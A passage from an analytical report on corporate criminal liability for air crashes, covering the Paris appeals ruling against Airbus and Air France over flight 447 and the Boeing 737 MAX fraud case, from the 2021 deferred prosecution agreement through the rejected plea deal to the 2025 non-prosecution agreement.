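But the chances are not independent here. A cockpit message, a stall procedure and better training could have helped only if the crew had been able to use them. If the co-pilots were too startled to take anything in, all three precautions would have failed together. The appeals court did not rely on adding chances together anyway, because it described each fault's contribution as certain, so each can be tested separately.

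### Would a cockpit message have saved the aircraft?

The first fault the appeals court listed concerns the ECAM, the screen that displays failures to an Airbus crew. The A330's computers had detected that the measured speeds could not be right and had rejected them, but the pilots received no message about this. The ECAM showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change in the flight controls. The court held that a general message giving the cause within the first few seconds would have allowed the crew to react correctly, and that Airbus should have introduced one after the first incidents involving all three probes.

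This message could have prevented the crash only if one of the co-pilots had read it, connected it with the airspeed procedure and persuaded the other to set the right nose angle and thrust. They probably had time to do this. The second co-pilot began reading out the ECAM messages 13 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and spent about seven seconds on them. Another 26 seconds passed before the continuous stall warning began. Shortly before the warning, the nose was only slightly above 6 degrees and the wings were under control.

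The messages that did appear changed rapidly, and the BEA thought that reading them took time and attention the co-pilots needed for flying. Crews are trained to rely on the ECAM to help organise their response, but on this flight it gave them only a list of symptoms.

The main objection is that the second co-pilot already knew what the message would have told him, since he had announced the loss of the speeds two seconds before he started reading the screen. He did not connect this with the procedure, and a message that only named the cause might not have helped him do so. Most of the 13 earlier crews had apparently recognised that their speeds were unreliable, but the BEA found no sign that any of them had used the procedure. The pilot who was flying had also begun pulling the nose up before he could have read anything.

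A message that named the procedure or listed its first steps would probably have saved the aircraft. It would have given the second co-pilot, who could offer his colleague only imprecise advice to descend, an instruction to read aloud. But the fault the court describes is the lack of a message explaining the cause, and it is hard to be certain that such a message alone would have changed what the pilots did.

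The evidence about Air France's training is stronger. All three pilots had done the airspeed exercise, but at low altitude and knowing it was coming. The simulated speeds were all wrong by a similar amount, so no alarm sounded. Over the Atlantic, the failure came without warning and set off many alarms, at an altitude where the margin between normal flight and a stall is small. The first mistake was a large, instinctive pull on the controls, made before anyone had to read a screen or choose a procedure. Practice in flying manually at high altitude would have addressed that mistake directly. Some doubt remains even here, because a simulator cannot fully reproduce the surprise.

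The court's finding on stall recovery is harder to defend. The procedure in force in 2009 was for pilots to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the first signs of a stall. It was not designed for an aircraft that had already stalled completely, and the court held that Airbus should have introduced one that was. But the crew never realised they were in a stall, so they had no reason to start a recovery procedure. The court also relied on experts who thought the aircraft could still recover at 35,000 feet. The BEA, however, thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, as the aircraft was falling through about that height.

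The finding on Airbus's safety rating is different because it does not depend only on the pilots. If the aircraft had been grounded, flight 447 would not have crashed, whatever its crew did. A "hazardous" rating would certainly have put more pressure on the regulator, EASA, to act, but it is less clear whether EASA would have done so before 1 June. By March 2009 it knew about the increase in incidents and had agreed with Airbus that they were "major". The prosecution's best answer is that EASA relied on Airbus's own analysis, which assumed that pilots would use a procedure they were not using.

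### The companies' defence of pilot error

Air France and Airbus had blamed the crew throughout. Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause of the accident and had broken any causal link with the company's earlier actions. The appeals court found that the evidence did not support this argument.

The BEA's findings support this argument. The aircraft was flying safely when the autopilot disconnected, and the simulation suggests that doing nothing would have been better than what the pilot did. Thirteen other crews had faced similar failures, also without a clear procedure in mind, and had landed. But a dangerous omission can help cause one crash even if other crews survived it, just as a missing handrail may be a cause of one person's fall even if thirteen others stumbled on the same stairs without falling.

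Earlier incidents suggest that the crew's behaviour could have been predicted, which weakens the defence. In November 2003 the probes froze on an A330 operated by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the control would go, and the stall warning sounded several times. They responded by pushing the nose down and kept the aircraft within 600 feet of its altitude.

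Other crews had also treated the stall warning as false. The BEA thought that many pilots might have ignored the first brief warnings, as the crew of flight 447 did. Ignoring a warning that sounds for 54 seconds is harder to explain as normal behaviour. Even so, Airbus and Air France had reason to expect that some crews would be confused and pull up, which were the first steps towards the stall.

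The appeals court could have convicted both companies without clearing the crew, but it held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, and Madec said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". Yet according to ETV Bharat, the court had not ruled out that the pilots made errors. These statements are consistent if Madec meant that the pilots had done their best with the preparation they had, and so were not to blame for their mistakes.

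The French airline pilots' union, SNPL, joined the case as a civil party at the start of the investigation to argue that the crew were not the only cause of the crash, according to TourMaG's *Crash du vol AF447 : Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel*. On the day of the ruling, the SNPL (2026) called the conviction an essential step in recognising who was responsible.

### The appeal to the Cour de cassation

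Both companies announced on the day of their conviction that they would appeal to the Cour de cassation. Airbus said it wanted the court to review the legal questions in the case. Air France regretted the ruling and pointed out that French courts had twice rejected its criminal liability, although the appeals court had overturned the first of those decisions in 2021. The airline acknowledged that its appeal would prolong the case for the families, according to Boursorama. Danièle Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads a victims' association, told reporters there was "no human, moral or legal justification" for continuing, CNA reported.

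The Cour de cassation can examine whether the appeals court applied the law correctly and gave adequate and consistent reasons, but it will not hear the aviation experts or decide again what happened in the cockpit. The companies' most promising argument may be that the appeals court treated a contribution to a dangerous situation as a certain contribution to the deaths. They could also argue that a court cannot leave open whether the pilots made errors and then hold the companies solely responsible, though this would matter less if the finding of causation is sound without the claim of sole responsibility.

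Attribution is another possible ground, if the appeals court did not identify the organ or representative at fault in each company. The published list of faults refers only to the companies, but the full ruling may well be more specific. Attribution matters most for decisions that engineers or training staff could have made without the board, such as the design of a cockpit message.

If the Cour de cassation rejects the appeals, the convictions become final. If it quashes the ruling, it would normally send the case to another appeals court, which could hear all the evidence about the flight a third time. Air France and Airbus do not have to pay the fines while the appeals are pending. No decision had been reported by early October 2026.

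## The fraud charge against Boeing and the 2021 agreement

The Paris appeals court found that Airbus had negligently underestimated a hazard in its dealings with the regulator, and that this had contributed to 228 deaths. American prosecutors also charged Boeing over its dealings with a regulator, but they charged it with deception rather than causing deaths. A judge did consider whether the alleged deception had killed anyone, but only because the victims' families asked him to.

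### What MCAS did

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing sets out the facts that the company admitted. Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in June 2011 to compete with a rival's more fuel-efficient aircraft. To save fuel, the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position changed how it flew. The nose tended to pitch up in a high-speed wind-up turn, a sharp corkscrew-like manoeuvre at about 60 to 80% of the speed of sound. Airline pilots do not fly this manoeuvre with passengers on board, but the FAA could have refused to certify the MAX if Boeing had not addressed the problem.

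The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) countered the 737 MAX's tendency to pitch up by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. In the original design, it could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn. Boeing then extended its range to speeds as low as Mach 0.2 if the aircraft registered a high angle of attack, so it could act at almost any speed the MAX flew, including during take-off and landing.

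The wider range made a false reading much more dangerous, because MCAS could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally and close to the ground. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused it to do so repeatedly, according to McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026). Creamer Media's *Boeing settles 737 Max fraud charge with $2.5bn agreement* reported that pilots could disable the system but that nobody had taught them how it worked.

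### What the technical pilots withheld

One group at the FAA decided whether the MAX was airworthy. Another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), decided how much extra training pilots of the previous 737 would need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level B meant a few hours on a computer or tablet. Level D meant sessions in a full-flight simulator, which can cost millions of dollars, and airlines would lose the pilots' flying time. The MAX was easier to sell to airlines that already flew 737s if their pilots could learn the differences on a tablet, so Boeing made Level B a design objective.

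Boeing relied on a small team of technical pilots to give the AEG the information it needed. The agreement does not name the two pilots at the centre of the case, but Creamer Media identified one as Mark Forkner. He was chief technical pilot for the MAX from early 2014 until July 2018, when the other pilot succeeded him. In December 2014 Forkner wrote to a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B, he would be blamed for costing it "tens of millions of dollars".

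In June 2015 Forkner and others told the AEG that MCAS could act only in a high-speed wind-up turn, as originally designed. Boeing later told the FAA's airworthiness staff that MCAS could act in a wider range of conditions, but nobody told the AEG. In August 2016 the AEG provisionally chose Level B training, assuming that Boeing would make no significant changes to the aircraft's systems.

On 15 November 2016, Forkner was flying a MAX simulator when MCAS activated at low speed. He messaged the other pilot that it was "running rampant" and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The other pilot replied that it was not a lie, because nobody had told them about the change. A senior engineer then confirmed to Forkner that MCAS could act outside wind-up turns.

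Until then, the two pilots' mistake had been honest, and the crime that Boeing admitted began when they failed to correct it. When an AEG employee asked Forkner about the simulator flight, he did not mention the wider range. A week after the flight, he proposed deleting a reference to MCAS from the AEG's draft report because it was "outside normal operating envelope". In January 2017 he reminded the AEG to delete it. The final report, in July 2017, required only Level B training. Both the report and the airlines' manuals left out MCAS.

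An email that Forkner sent five days before the simulator flight is good evidence of a motive. It concerned another change to the flight controls, and he warned that telling the regulators about a new difference would be "a huge threat" to the Level B decision.

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, Forkner's successor continued the deception by telling the AEG that he had not previously known about the wider range. He also caused Boeing to give a misleading presentation, which said that the AEG had agreed to remove MCAS from the report but did not disclose the pilots' messages about the simulator.

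### Why prosecutors charged fraud

Section 371 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for two or more people to conspire to defraud the United States. This includes dishonestly interfering with the work of a government body, even if the government loses no money. Prosecutors alleged that the two pilots had interfered with the AEG's decision on training. The pilots had acted as part of their jobs and partly for Boeing's benefit, so under respondeat superior their crime was also Boeing's.

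This charge avoided the problem that had defeated most of the SabreTech case, because it did not depend on the breach of an underlying regulation. The main evidence was also in writing. In a 2024 court filing, the U.S. Department of Justice called the conspiracy "the most serious readily provable offense".

A homicide charge would have been much harder to bring. Federal manslaughter law mainly covers deaths in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as federal land and American ships, but these aircraft belonged to foreign airlines and crashed off Indonesia and in Ethiopia. Prosecutors would also have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Boeing caused the deaths and that its fault went beyond ordinary carelessness. The French offence covers ordinary carelessness, and it applies to crashes abroad, at least where some of the dead are French.

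The disadvantage of the fraud charge was that a trial would have covered only what two Boeing technical pilots told one office of the FAA. Prosecutors would have had little reason to investigate who decided that MCAS should rely on a single sensor, who widened the system's operating range, or whether anyone had considered what a false reading could do just after take-off. The two pilots did not design the system, and one of them learned about the wider range by accident.

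The charge did not cover the certification of the aircraft either. Boeing had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range, and the agency still certified the MAX. This counted in Boeing's favour, but it does not show how well those officials understood the danger or whether Boeing had analysed it properly.

The most serious omission is the decision to keep the MAX flying after the first crash. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and the conspiracy that Boeing admitted had ended about three months earlier, in December 2018. For the time between the crashes, the admitted facts cover the misleading statements to the AEG and Boeing's proposals to change MCAS. By then Boeing and the FAA knew that the system had activated on the Lion Air flight. The question of whether it was reckless to let airlines fly the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software is the part of the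 case most like manslaughter. Boeing would have had a defence, since the FAA had also kept the fleet in service and had issued an emergency directive on how to deactivate MCAS, but nobody had to decide whether that defence was good enough.

### The terms of the deal

Prosecutors filed the charge and the DPA together on 7 January 2021. Boeing accepted responsibility for its employees' acts and agreed that prosecutors could use the statement of facts as evidence if they later took the case to trial, so breaking the agreement would be risky. It also promised not to contradict those facts in public. If a spokesperson did so, Boeing would have five business days from the prosecutors' complaint to repudiate the remark.

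The agreement ran for three years, and prosecutors could extend it by up to one more. After it expired, they had six months to check whether Boeing had broken it before asking the judge to dismiss the charge.

Boeing also had to run a compliance programme to prevent and detect breaches of American fraud law, especially in its dealings with regulators and airlines. Senior managers had to support the programme visibly, and the company had to assess its risks, review its policies at least once a year, train staff and let them report wrongdoing confidentially. These duties did not concern the safety of the aircraft, but prosecutors gave Boeing credit for safety reforms it had already made, such as creating a permanent safety committee on its board and having all engineers report to the chief engineer.

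Boeing tested its own compliance programme instead of having a corporate monitor. It met prosecutors at least every three months and sent them confidential written reports. Prosecutors said they did not require a monitor because the misconduct was not widespread, involved few employees and had not been facilitated by senior management. They also noted that other employees had told the FAA's airworthiness staff about the wider range, and that Boeing had improved its compliance programme.

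These reasons are plausible if the offence was a lie by two pilots. But they depend on the charge being narrow, since prosecutors had not charged anyone over the design of MCAS or the decision to keep flying. Boeing's record also gave prosecutors little reason to let it report on itself. It had frustrated the first six months of the investigation, and it had a criminal conviction from 1989 and a non-prosecution agreement from 2006.

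### Where the $2.5 billion went

| Payment | Amount | Share of total | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | 10% | US Treasury |
| Compensation for the grounding of the MAX | $1.77 billion | 70% | Boeing's airline customers |
| Fund for the families | $500 million | 20% | Heirs and relatives of the 346 people who died |

Most of the money went to Boeing's airline customers, and the agreement let Boeing subtract anything it had already paid them for the grounding. According to Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*, Boeing took a charge of $743.6 million for the settlement, equal to the penalty plus the families' fund. Boeing had apparently already accounted for the airlines' compensation, in which case the settlement's total of over $2.5 billion was more than three times the new cost.

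The families' fund provided an average of about $1.45 million for each person who died. Boeing had to propose three candidates to administer it. Prosecutors chose one and made the final decisions on who received what. A family that took the money could still sue Boeing.

The criminal penalty came from the US Sentencing Guidelines, which tie a company's fine to what it gained from the offense. Boeing had estimated that simulator training for the MAX would cost it $243.6 million, and the amount it saved by avoiding that training became the base fine.

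The next step was a culpability score, which determines how far to multiply the base fine. Every company starts with 5 points. Prosecutors added 2 because an employee with substantial authority had taken part in the offence, been wilfully ignorant of it or condoned it, and subtracted 2 because Boeing had cooperated and accepted responsibility. A score of 5 means a fine of between one and two times the base:

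$243.6 million × 1 = $243.6 million

$243.6 million × 2 = $487.2 million

Prosecutors chose the bottom of the range, so the penalty by itself only took back what Boeing had saved by not paying for simulator training. The calculation left out what others had lost, although the compensation for airlines alone was more than seven times the base fine. A finding that top management had taken part would have increased the score, so the view that only two pilots were to blame kept the penalty down and also spared Boeing a monitor.

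### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

The DPA did not protect individuals from prosecution. Boeing had admitted a conspiracy between two employees, both pilots. Prosecutors later charged one of them, Forkner, but a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Prosecutors never charged the other.

Forkner's acquittal does not necessarily contradict Boeing's admission, because the two concerned different offences. The jury decided that prosecutors had not proved beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had defrauded Boeing's airline customers, while Boeing had admitted conspiring to deceive the AEG. Boeing had also promised never to deny the facts in the agreement, but its employees, including Forkner, could dispute them in their own cases.

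But both cases depended on Forkner's intent to deceive, and a jury was not convinced of it. His messages leave some room for doubt, since he told his colleague that a simulator engineer "thinks" MCAS was active at low speed, and he may not have understood how much this mattered. In August 2022, five months after the acquittal, government lawyers argued in court that the pilots had known little about the practical effects of the wider range.

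The pilots' emails are still strong evidence that they hid the change. Forkner learned that the AEG had been misinformed, asked an engineer to confirm it, and then twice asked the AEG to delete references to MCAS, citing grounds he had reason to know were out of date. A company's admission adds less to this evidence than a conviction at trial would. Boeing had to weigh the penalty against the cost and uncertainty of a trial, so settling could make sense even if it thought its pilots might be acquitted. Forkner had more reason to contest the charges because he faced prison.

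### How the crash victims became crime victims

The families learned about the DPA from the media, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. In February 2020 their representative, Thomas Gallagher, had asked the Justice Department whether it was investigating. The department's ombudsman for victims passed on the FBI's answer that the bureau was not investigating the crash and did not know of any open case at the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memo and Order setting Evidentiary Hearing* (2022). Prosecutors were already investigating Boeing at the time.

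In December 2021, relatives of people killed in the 737 MAX crashes asked Judge Reed O'Connor to find that prosecutors had violated their rights under the Crime Victims' Rights Act. Prosecutors responded that the people who died were not victims of the crime charged against Boeing. At a hearing in May 2022, O'Connor apologised to the families for his part in the failure to inform them, as Law360's *Texas Judge Apologizes to 737 Max Families for Boeing Flub* reported.

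The CVRA defines a crime victim as someone whom a federal offence has "directly and proximately harmed". The families therefore had to prove that the crashes would not have happened without the conspiracy, and that a disaster of this kind was a foreseeable result of it. They only had to show that both points were more likely true than not. O'Connor heard evidence on two days in August from Christopher Keyes, a pilot who had worked for the FAA, and Vickie Norton, a pilot with training in how to recover from a false MCAS activation.

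He accepted their account in the *Second Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2022) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. If the AEG had known about the wider range, it would have required Level D training, as it eventually did. It would also have kept MCAS in its report, so the airlines' manuals would have covered it. Regulators in Indonesia and Ethiopia would have followed the FAA's lead, as foreign regulators usually do. Pilots with that training would have known to use the cutout switches that stop MCAS from moving the stabiliser, and Norton thought they could then have landed both aircraft safely.

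A long causal argument can fail even if each step is likely. If four independent steps were each 80% likely, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41%. But neither Boeing nor the prosecutors contradicted the families' factual evidence, so O'Connor had good reason to consider each step much more likely than 80%.

The prosecutors who had charged the conspiracy nevertheless argued that it had not caused the crashes. They pointed out that Lion Air's aircraft had an incorrectly installed sensor and other maintenance problems. O'Connor replied that an event can have more than one cause. Norton also described an earlier flight on the same aircraft, in which MCAS had activated wrongly but a third pilot in the cockpit had helped the crew to use the switches. That flight shows that the switches worked and suggests that a crew without the training could survive, though perhaps only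 with help.

The prosecutors' argument about the Ethiopian crash was better. By March 2019 the aviation world knew about MCAS, and the FAA's emergency directive had included some instructions for deactivating it. O'Connor thought this did not show that the pilots had all the information they needed, because Boeing's employees had continued to mislead the FAA. But the AEG had learned about the wider range after the first crash. By then Forkner's successor was mainly concealing what he had known earlier, and admitting it would not have helped anyone fly the aircraft. A stronger reason for O'Connor's conclusion is that written instructions are a poor substitute for simulator practice, which Level D would have required before either crash.

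Prosecutors argued that the two pilots could not have foreseen the crashes because they had not understood what MCAS might do at low speed. O'Connor held that they needed only to foresee a general danger, and that anyone could see that poorly trained pilots might crash. Boeing had also acknowledged, in a message in evidence, that most countries defer to the FAA.

The October 2022 ruling is the only judicial finding that Boeing's crime killed 346 people. Like the flight 447 trials, it concerned what pilots would have done with better training, but a French criminal court would have had to be certain of the answer.

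### Why no remedy followed

O'Connor also found that prosecutors had violated the CVRA by negotiating the DPA without conferring with the families. The families asked him to reject the agreement or to remove the clause that protected Boeing from prosecution. He refused in February 2023 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Third Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2023).

The Speedy Trial Act normally requires a federal criminal trial to begin within 70 days, but it allows a longer delay for a DPA "with the approval of the court". The families argued that this phrase let a judge reject the agreement's terms. O'Connor followed two federal appeals courts that had read the phrase more narrowly. In their view, a judge checks that the delay is really meant to let the defendant show good conduct, not to avoid the deadline.

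Judges also have an inherent power to supervise their cases, but O'Connor thought he could use it against a DPA only if the agreement involved something like bad faith or clear illegality. He found that prosecutors had made an honest legal error about who counted as a victim. They said the false answer to Gallagher resulted from an internal misunderstanding.

O'Connor thought prosecutors had since largely respected the families' rights. Attorney General Merrick Garland had attended one meeting, and in November 2022 prosecutors spent five hours discussing remedies with several hundred relatives. They then supported the families' request for an arraignment, a public hearing at which a defendant answers the charge. Thirteen representatives of the victims spoke at that hearing in January 2023. Boeing pleaded not guilty, although it had admitted the facts two years earlier and promised not to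 contradict them.

Meeting prosecutors after the deal gave the families little chance to influence it, because prosecutors had already promised not to pursue the charge if Boeing complied. In December 2023, the Fifth Circuit agreed that a judge could not remove the clause protecting Boeing and keep the rest of the agreement, because that clause was the main thing Boeing had received in return for its promises. But the court recognised part of the families' problem, and told O'Connor that he would have to consider their rights and the public interest if prosecutors later asked him to end the case.

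Judge Edith Brown Clement agreed with the decision but added that it did not prevent a judge from setting aside a whole deferred prosecution agreement over a violation of the Crime Victims' Rights Act. If judges lacked that power, she warned, prosecutors and defendants could negotiate in secret and hope that a judge would accept the result years later. Her point is persuasive because setting aside the whole agreement would return both sides to where they were before the violation, without a judge writing new terms for them.

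### The door plug and the finding of breach

In his February 2023 ruling, O'Connor also said that the facts did not show Boeing was a continuing threat to public safety, The Texas Tribune (2023) reported. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died in the accident, which happened two days before the DPA's three-year term was due to end.

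On 14 May 2024 prosecutors told O'Connor that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. The Department of Justice did not cite the blowout as the breach. The provisions it cited include those on senior managers' commitment, compliance policies, risk assessments and annual reviews.

A panel coming off an aircraft would not in itself have breached the DPA, because the agreement did not require Boeing to build aircraft properly. The accident would have mattered if, for example, an employee had lied to the FAA about the work on the panel, or if the accident had exposed weak controls against such lies. It may also have made prosecutors less willing to overlook failings in the compliance programme. They were still within the six months the agreement gave them to look for a breach.

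The finding undermines the decision not to appoint a monitor. A monitor might have reported the weaknesses in time for Boeing to correct them, but prosecutors announced their conclusion four months after the agreement's term had ended. The agreement also left that conclusion to the prosecutors' "sole discretion", though Boeing had 30 days to respond before they could decide whether to prosecute.

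The government could now prosecute Boeing for the original conspiracy and for any other federal crime that prosecutors knew about. At a trial, they could show the jury the statement of facts about MCAS, which Boeing had promised not to dispute.

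## How Boeing's guilty plea failed and the charge was dismissed

In May 2024, prosecutors declared that Boeing had breached their 2021 settlement, which meant they could again choose to take the company to trial, negotiate a guilty plea or settle without a conviction. They negotiated a plea, but Judge O'Connor rejected it. They then settled without a conviction, which he thought he had no power to stop.

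### What prosecutors meant by a breach

In an attachment to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), prosecutors explained the breach by connecting fraud with the way Boeing built its aircraft. Before Boeing delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, one of its employees certifies to the FAA that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. That employee relies on the factory's records, so false records may make the certificate false.

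The attachment is mainly about out-of-sequence work, in which mechanics finish or correct a step after the aircraft has moved to a later stage. The job is then harder, and they may have to remove parts that others have installed. Between 2021 and 2023, Boeing warned in several of its own risk assessments that out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. According to prosecutors, senior executives gave priority to keeping aircraft moving through the factories. The compliance department took no part in the assessments, so it never considered whether the pressure to keep production moving might lead staff to falsify records.

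This account relates more closely to aircraft safety than the original charge did, but it describes weak controls against fraud rather than an actual fraud. Prosecutors also acknowledged that Boeing had appointed its first chief compliance officer in 2020 and since trained staff to be open with regulators. Boeing agreed only that the attachment expressed the prosecutors' views. It hinted in court that it had legitimate arguments against the finding, but the DPA had left the decision to prosecutors alone.

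### The terms of the guilty plea

Boeing and the prosecutors filed their plea agreement on 24 July 2024. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), Boeing would plead guilty to the conspiracy charge and spend three years on probation. It would also pay the statutory maximum fine of $487.2 million, twice what it had saved on simulator training.

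Boeing had already paid half of this under the DPA, which required prosecutors to recommend that the judge give it credit for the earlier payment:

$487.2 million − $243.6 million = $243.6 million

The breach effectively moved Boeing from the bottom of the sentencing range to the top. The statute also allows a fine of twice what other people lost, if that is higher, but prosecutors again counted only Boeing's gain.

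The agreement let O'Connor decide whether Boeing owed the families restitution, and how much. Boeing could contest any claim. The families might have had difficulty making their case, because prosecutors had said they had no evidence that the deception played a role in the crashes, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*. O'Connor, however, had found in 2022 that the deception did play a role.

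Boeing also had to invest at least $455 million in compliance, quality and safety during its probation, and its directors had to meet the families within four months of the sentence.

The parties made their plea agreement under Rule 11(c)(1)(C) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which lets them agree on a sentence that the judge must impose if he accepts the agreement. If he rejects it, he must let the defendant withdraw the plea. He has broad discretion to reject it, for example because the sentence is too lenient or the agreement is against the public interest, but he cannot rewrite its terms.

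### Who would choose the monitor

Under the plea agreement, prosecutors would advertise for a corporate monitor and pick six candidates, and Boeing could rule out one of them. Prosecutors would then tell O'Connor, in a sealed filing, whom they intended to appoint. If he raised no concerns within 10 days, the appointment would go ahead. The monitor would send prosecutors a confidential report each year and file a public summary.

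The families wanted the judge to choose the monitor and receive the monitor's reports. They argued that prosecutors had been supervising Boeing since 2021 and had failed to make it comply. Prosecutors replied that they had long experience with monitors. Boeing mainly wanted the monitor to deal only with fraud and not interfere with the FAA.

Under the agreement, Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire a monitor, but O'Connor could not make following the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations a condition of probation. Prosecutors would enforce the recommendations themselves, which they said would save the probation office's resources.

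O'Connor rejected the agreement on 5 December 2024. Most of the reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2024) concerns a clause under which prosecutors would select the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". Prosecutors assured him they would choose on merit alone. He doubted this because they had also told him that "diversity" meant roughly what it did in a 2021 presidential order, which expressly mentioned race. He was also concerned that Boeing might consider race when it ruled out a candidate. Boeing had published targets for increasing its share of Black employees and removed them from its website after he asked for further arguments on the clause.

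The judge's other reason for rejecting the agreement was that it marginalised the court. If hiring a monitor was a proper condition of probation, he reasoned, following the monitor's recommendations was too. Prosecutors had supervised Boeing for three years and said it had still broken its promises, so he thought "the public interest requires the Court to step in".

The second reason is much stronger. Boeing could have hired a monitor, ignored all the monitor's recommendations on fraud and still met the conditions of its probation. Only prosecutors could have objected. The diversity clause was standard wording from Justice Department policy, and the parties could have deleted it without changing anything else. Law professors told Bloomberg Law that O'Connor had gone further than necessary (*Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say*, 2024).

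O'Connor's order left room for a similar plea with a stronger role for the court, because his objections were not that the fine was too small or the charge too narrow. He gave the parties thirty days to tell him how they would proceed.

### The non-prosecution agreement

No second plea agreement followed. A new administration took over the Justice Department in January 2025, and O'Connor scheduled the trial for June. On 16 May, prosecutors told the families in a video call that they were considering a non-prosecution agreement. They announced an agreement in principle a week later and signed it on 29 May, the same day they asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Two senators and a lawyer for some of the families had urged prosecutors to continue the case, but prosecutors quickly refused, according to Daily Sabah's *US strikes deal letting Boeing avoid prosecution, DOJ says*.

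| | Plea agreement, July 2024 | NPA, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Yes | No |
| Further penalty | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Further money for the families | Whatever the judge ordered | $444.5 million |
| Investment in compliance, quality and safety | At least $455 million | At least $455 million |
| Outside check | Monitor chosen by prosecutors | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
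| Length | Three years | Two years, with up to one more |

The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) considered an NPA about the best outcome a company could get short of prosecutors declining to act, especially if it had already been charged. Boeing avoided a conviction, but it had to admit again that its employees' conduct amounted to a crime under section 371 and promise not to contradict this in public.

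The NPA's main advantage for the families was that it guaranteed $444.5 million, whereas under the plea agreement they might have received more or nothing. The families were divided over it. Boeing's lawyer, Paul Clement, later told the appeals court that more than 60 families "affirmatively supported" the NPA and that dozens more did not oppose it. But the agreement gave them a financial reason not to object, because Boeing paid the money into an escrow account and it could not be released until the judge dismissed the charge. A family that needed the money might have wanted the dismissal even if it would have preferred a trial.

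### What the $1.1 billion consisted of

The Fifth Circuit later described the NPA as requiring Boeing to "pay $1.1 billion in fines". In fact only about a fifth of that sum was a fine:

| Part | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty still owed | $243.6 million | 21% |
| Compensation for the families | $444.5 million | 39% |
| Boeing's investment in its own programmes | $455 million | 40% |
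| Total | $1,143.1 million | 100% |

Some reports give the penalty as $487.2 million, which is also correct but includes the half Boeing paid in 2021. Adding the full penalty to the other two amounts gives almost $1.4 billion. Boeing told investors when it signed the NPA that it had already recorded the remaining half of the penalty as an expense in 2024.

The largest part of the $1.1 billion is money that Boeing spends on itself. The NPA counts spending from 24 July 2024, the date of the plea agreement, so Boeing may have spent some of it before it signed. Some of it would probably have happened without any agreement. Prosecutors calculated in 2024 that $455 million over three years was about 75% more per year than Boeing's existing budget for compliance. On that basis, the annual figures are:

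$455 million ÷ 3 = about $152 million required

$152 million ÷ 1.75 = about $87 million already budgeted

The agreement would then add about $65 million a year, or $195 million over three years. The actual increase could be smaller. Spending on quality and safety also counts toward the $455 million, but the 75% comparison covers only the compliance budget.

### A consultant in place of the monitor

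The compliance consultant assesses Boeing's progress, recommends improvements and reports to prosecutors. A monitor would have done much the same work, but Boeing chooses the consultant, and no judge supervises the company or the consultant now that the case is over.

Prosecutors had changed their minds about how much supervision Boeing needed. In July 2024 they wanted a monitor because Boeing had not fully implemented or tested its controls against fraud. Ten months later they cited "meaningful improvements" in Boeing's compliance programme and the FAA's commitment to continue its closer oversight.

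The FAA is a poor substitute for a fraud monitor. Its inspectors can look for loose bolts and missing paperwork, but Boeing had admitted deceiving the FAA, and the prosecutors' account of the breach concerned the risk that Boeing would mislead the agency again. A monitor could have examined how Boeing decided what to tell the FAA, which mainly sees the result of those decisions.

The NPA has one strong safeguard against false reporting. Boeing must promptly tell prosecutors about any evidence that its staff have defrauded a regulator or an airline. When the term ends, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that Boeing has done so, and the chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that its compliance programme meets the agreed standard. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be a federal crime, so these executives have a personal reason to check,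 which the fine does not give them.

The choice of a consultant also fits a wider change in Justice Department policy. Under a 2008 memorandum, prosecutors were to select monitors on merit, avoid conflicts of interest and choose in a way that would inspire public confidence. The department supplemented the memorandum in 2018, and in 2023 added the diversity wording that O'Connor objected to. On 12 May 2025, seventeen days before Boeing signed the NPA, the head of the Criminal Division, Matthew Galeotti, issued another memorandum that made monitors harder to justify. Prosecutors were to impose one only if the benefits outweighed the cost and the burden on the company. They had to consider whether a regulator already supervised the company and how good its compliance programme was, and they had to cap the monitor's fees.

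Boeing's agreement relies on both considerations. Under the same policy, a large AI developer with no regulator equivalent to the FAA would have a weaker argument against a monitor.

### Why a judge can reject a plea more easily than a dismissal

Prosecutors needed O'Connor's leave to dismiss the charge under Rule 48(a), which does not say when a judge may refuse.

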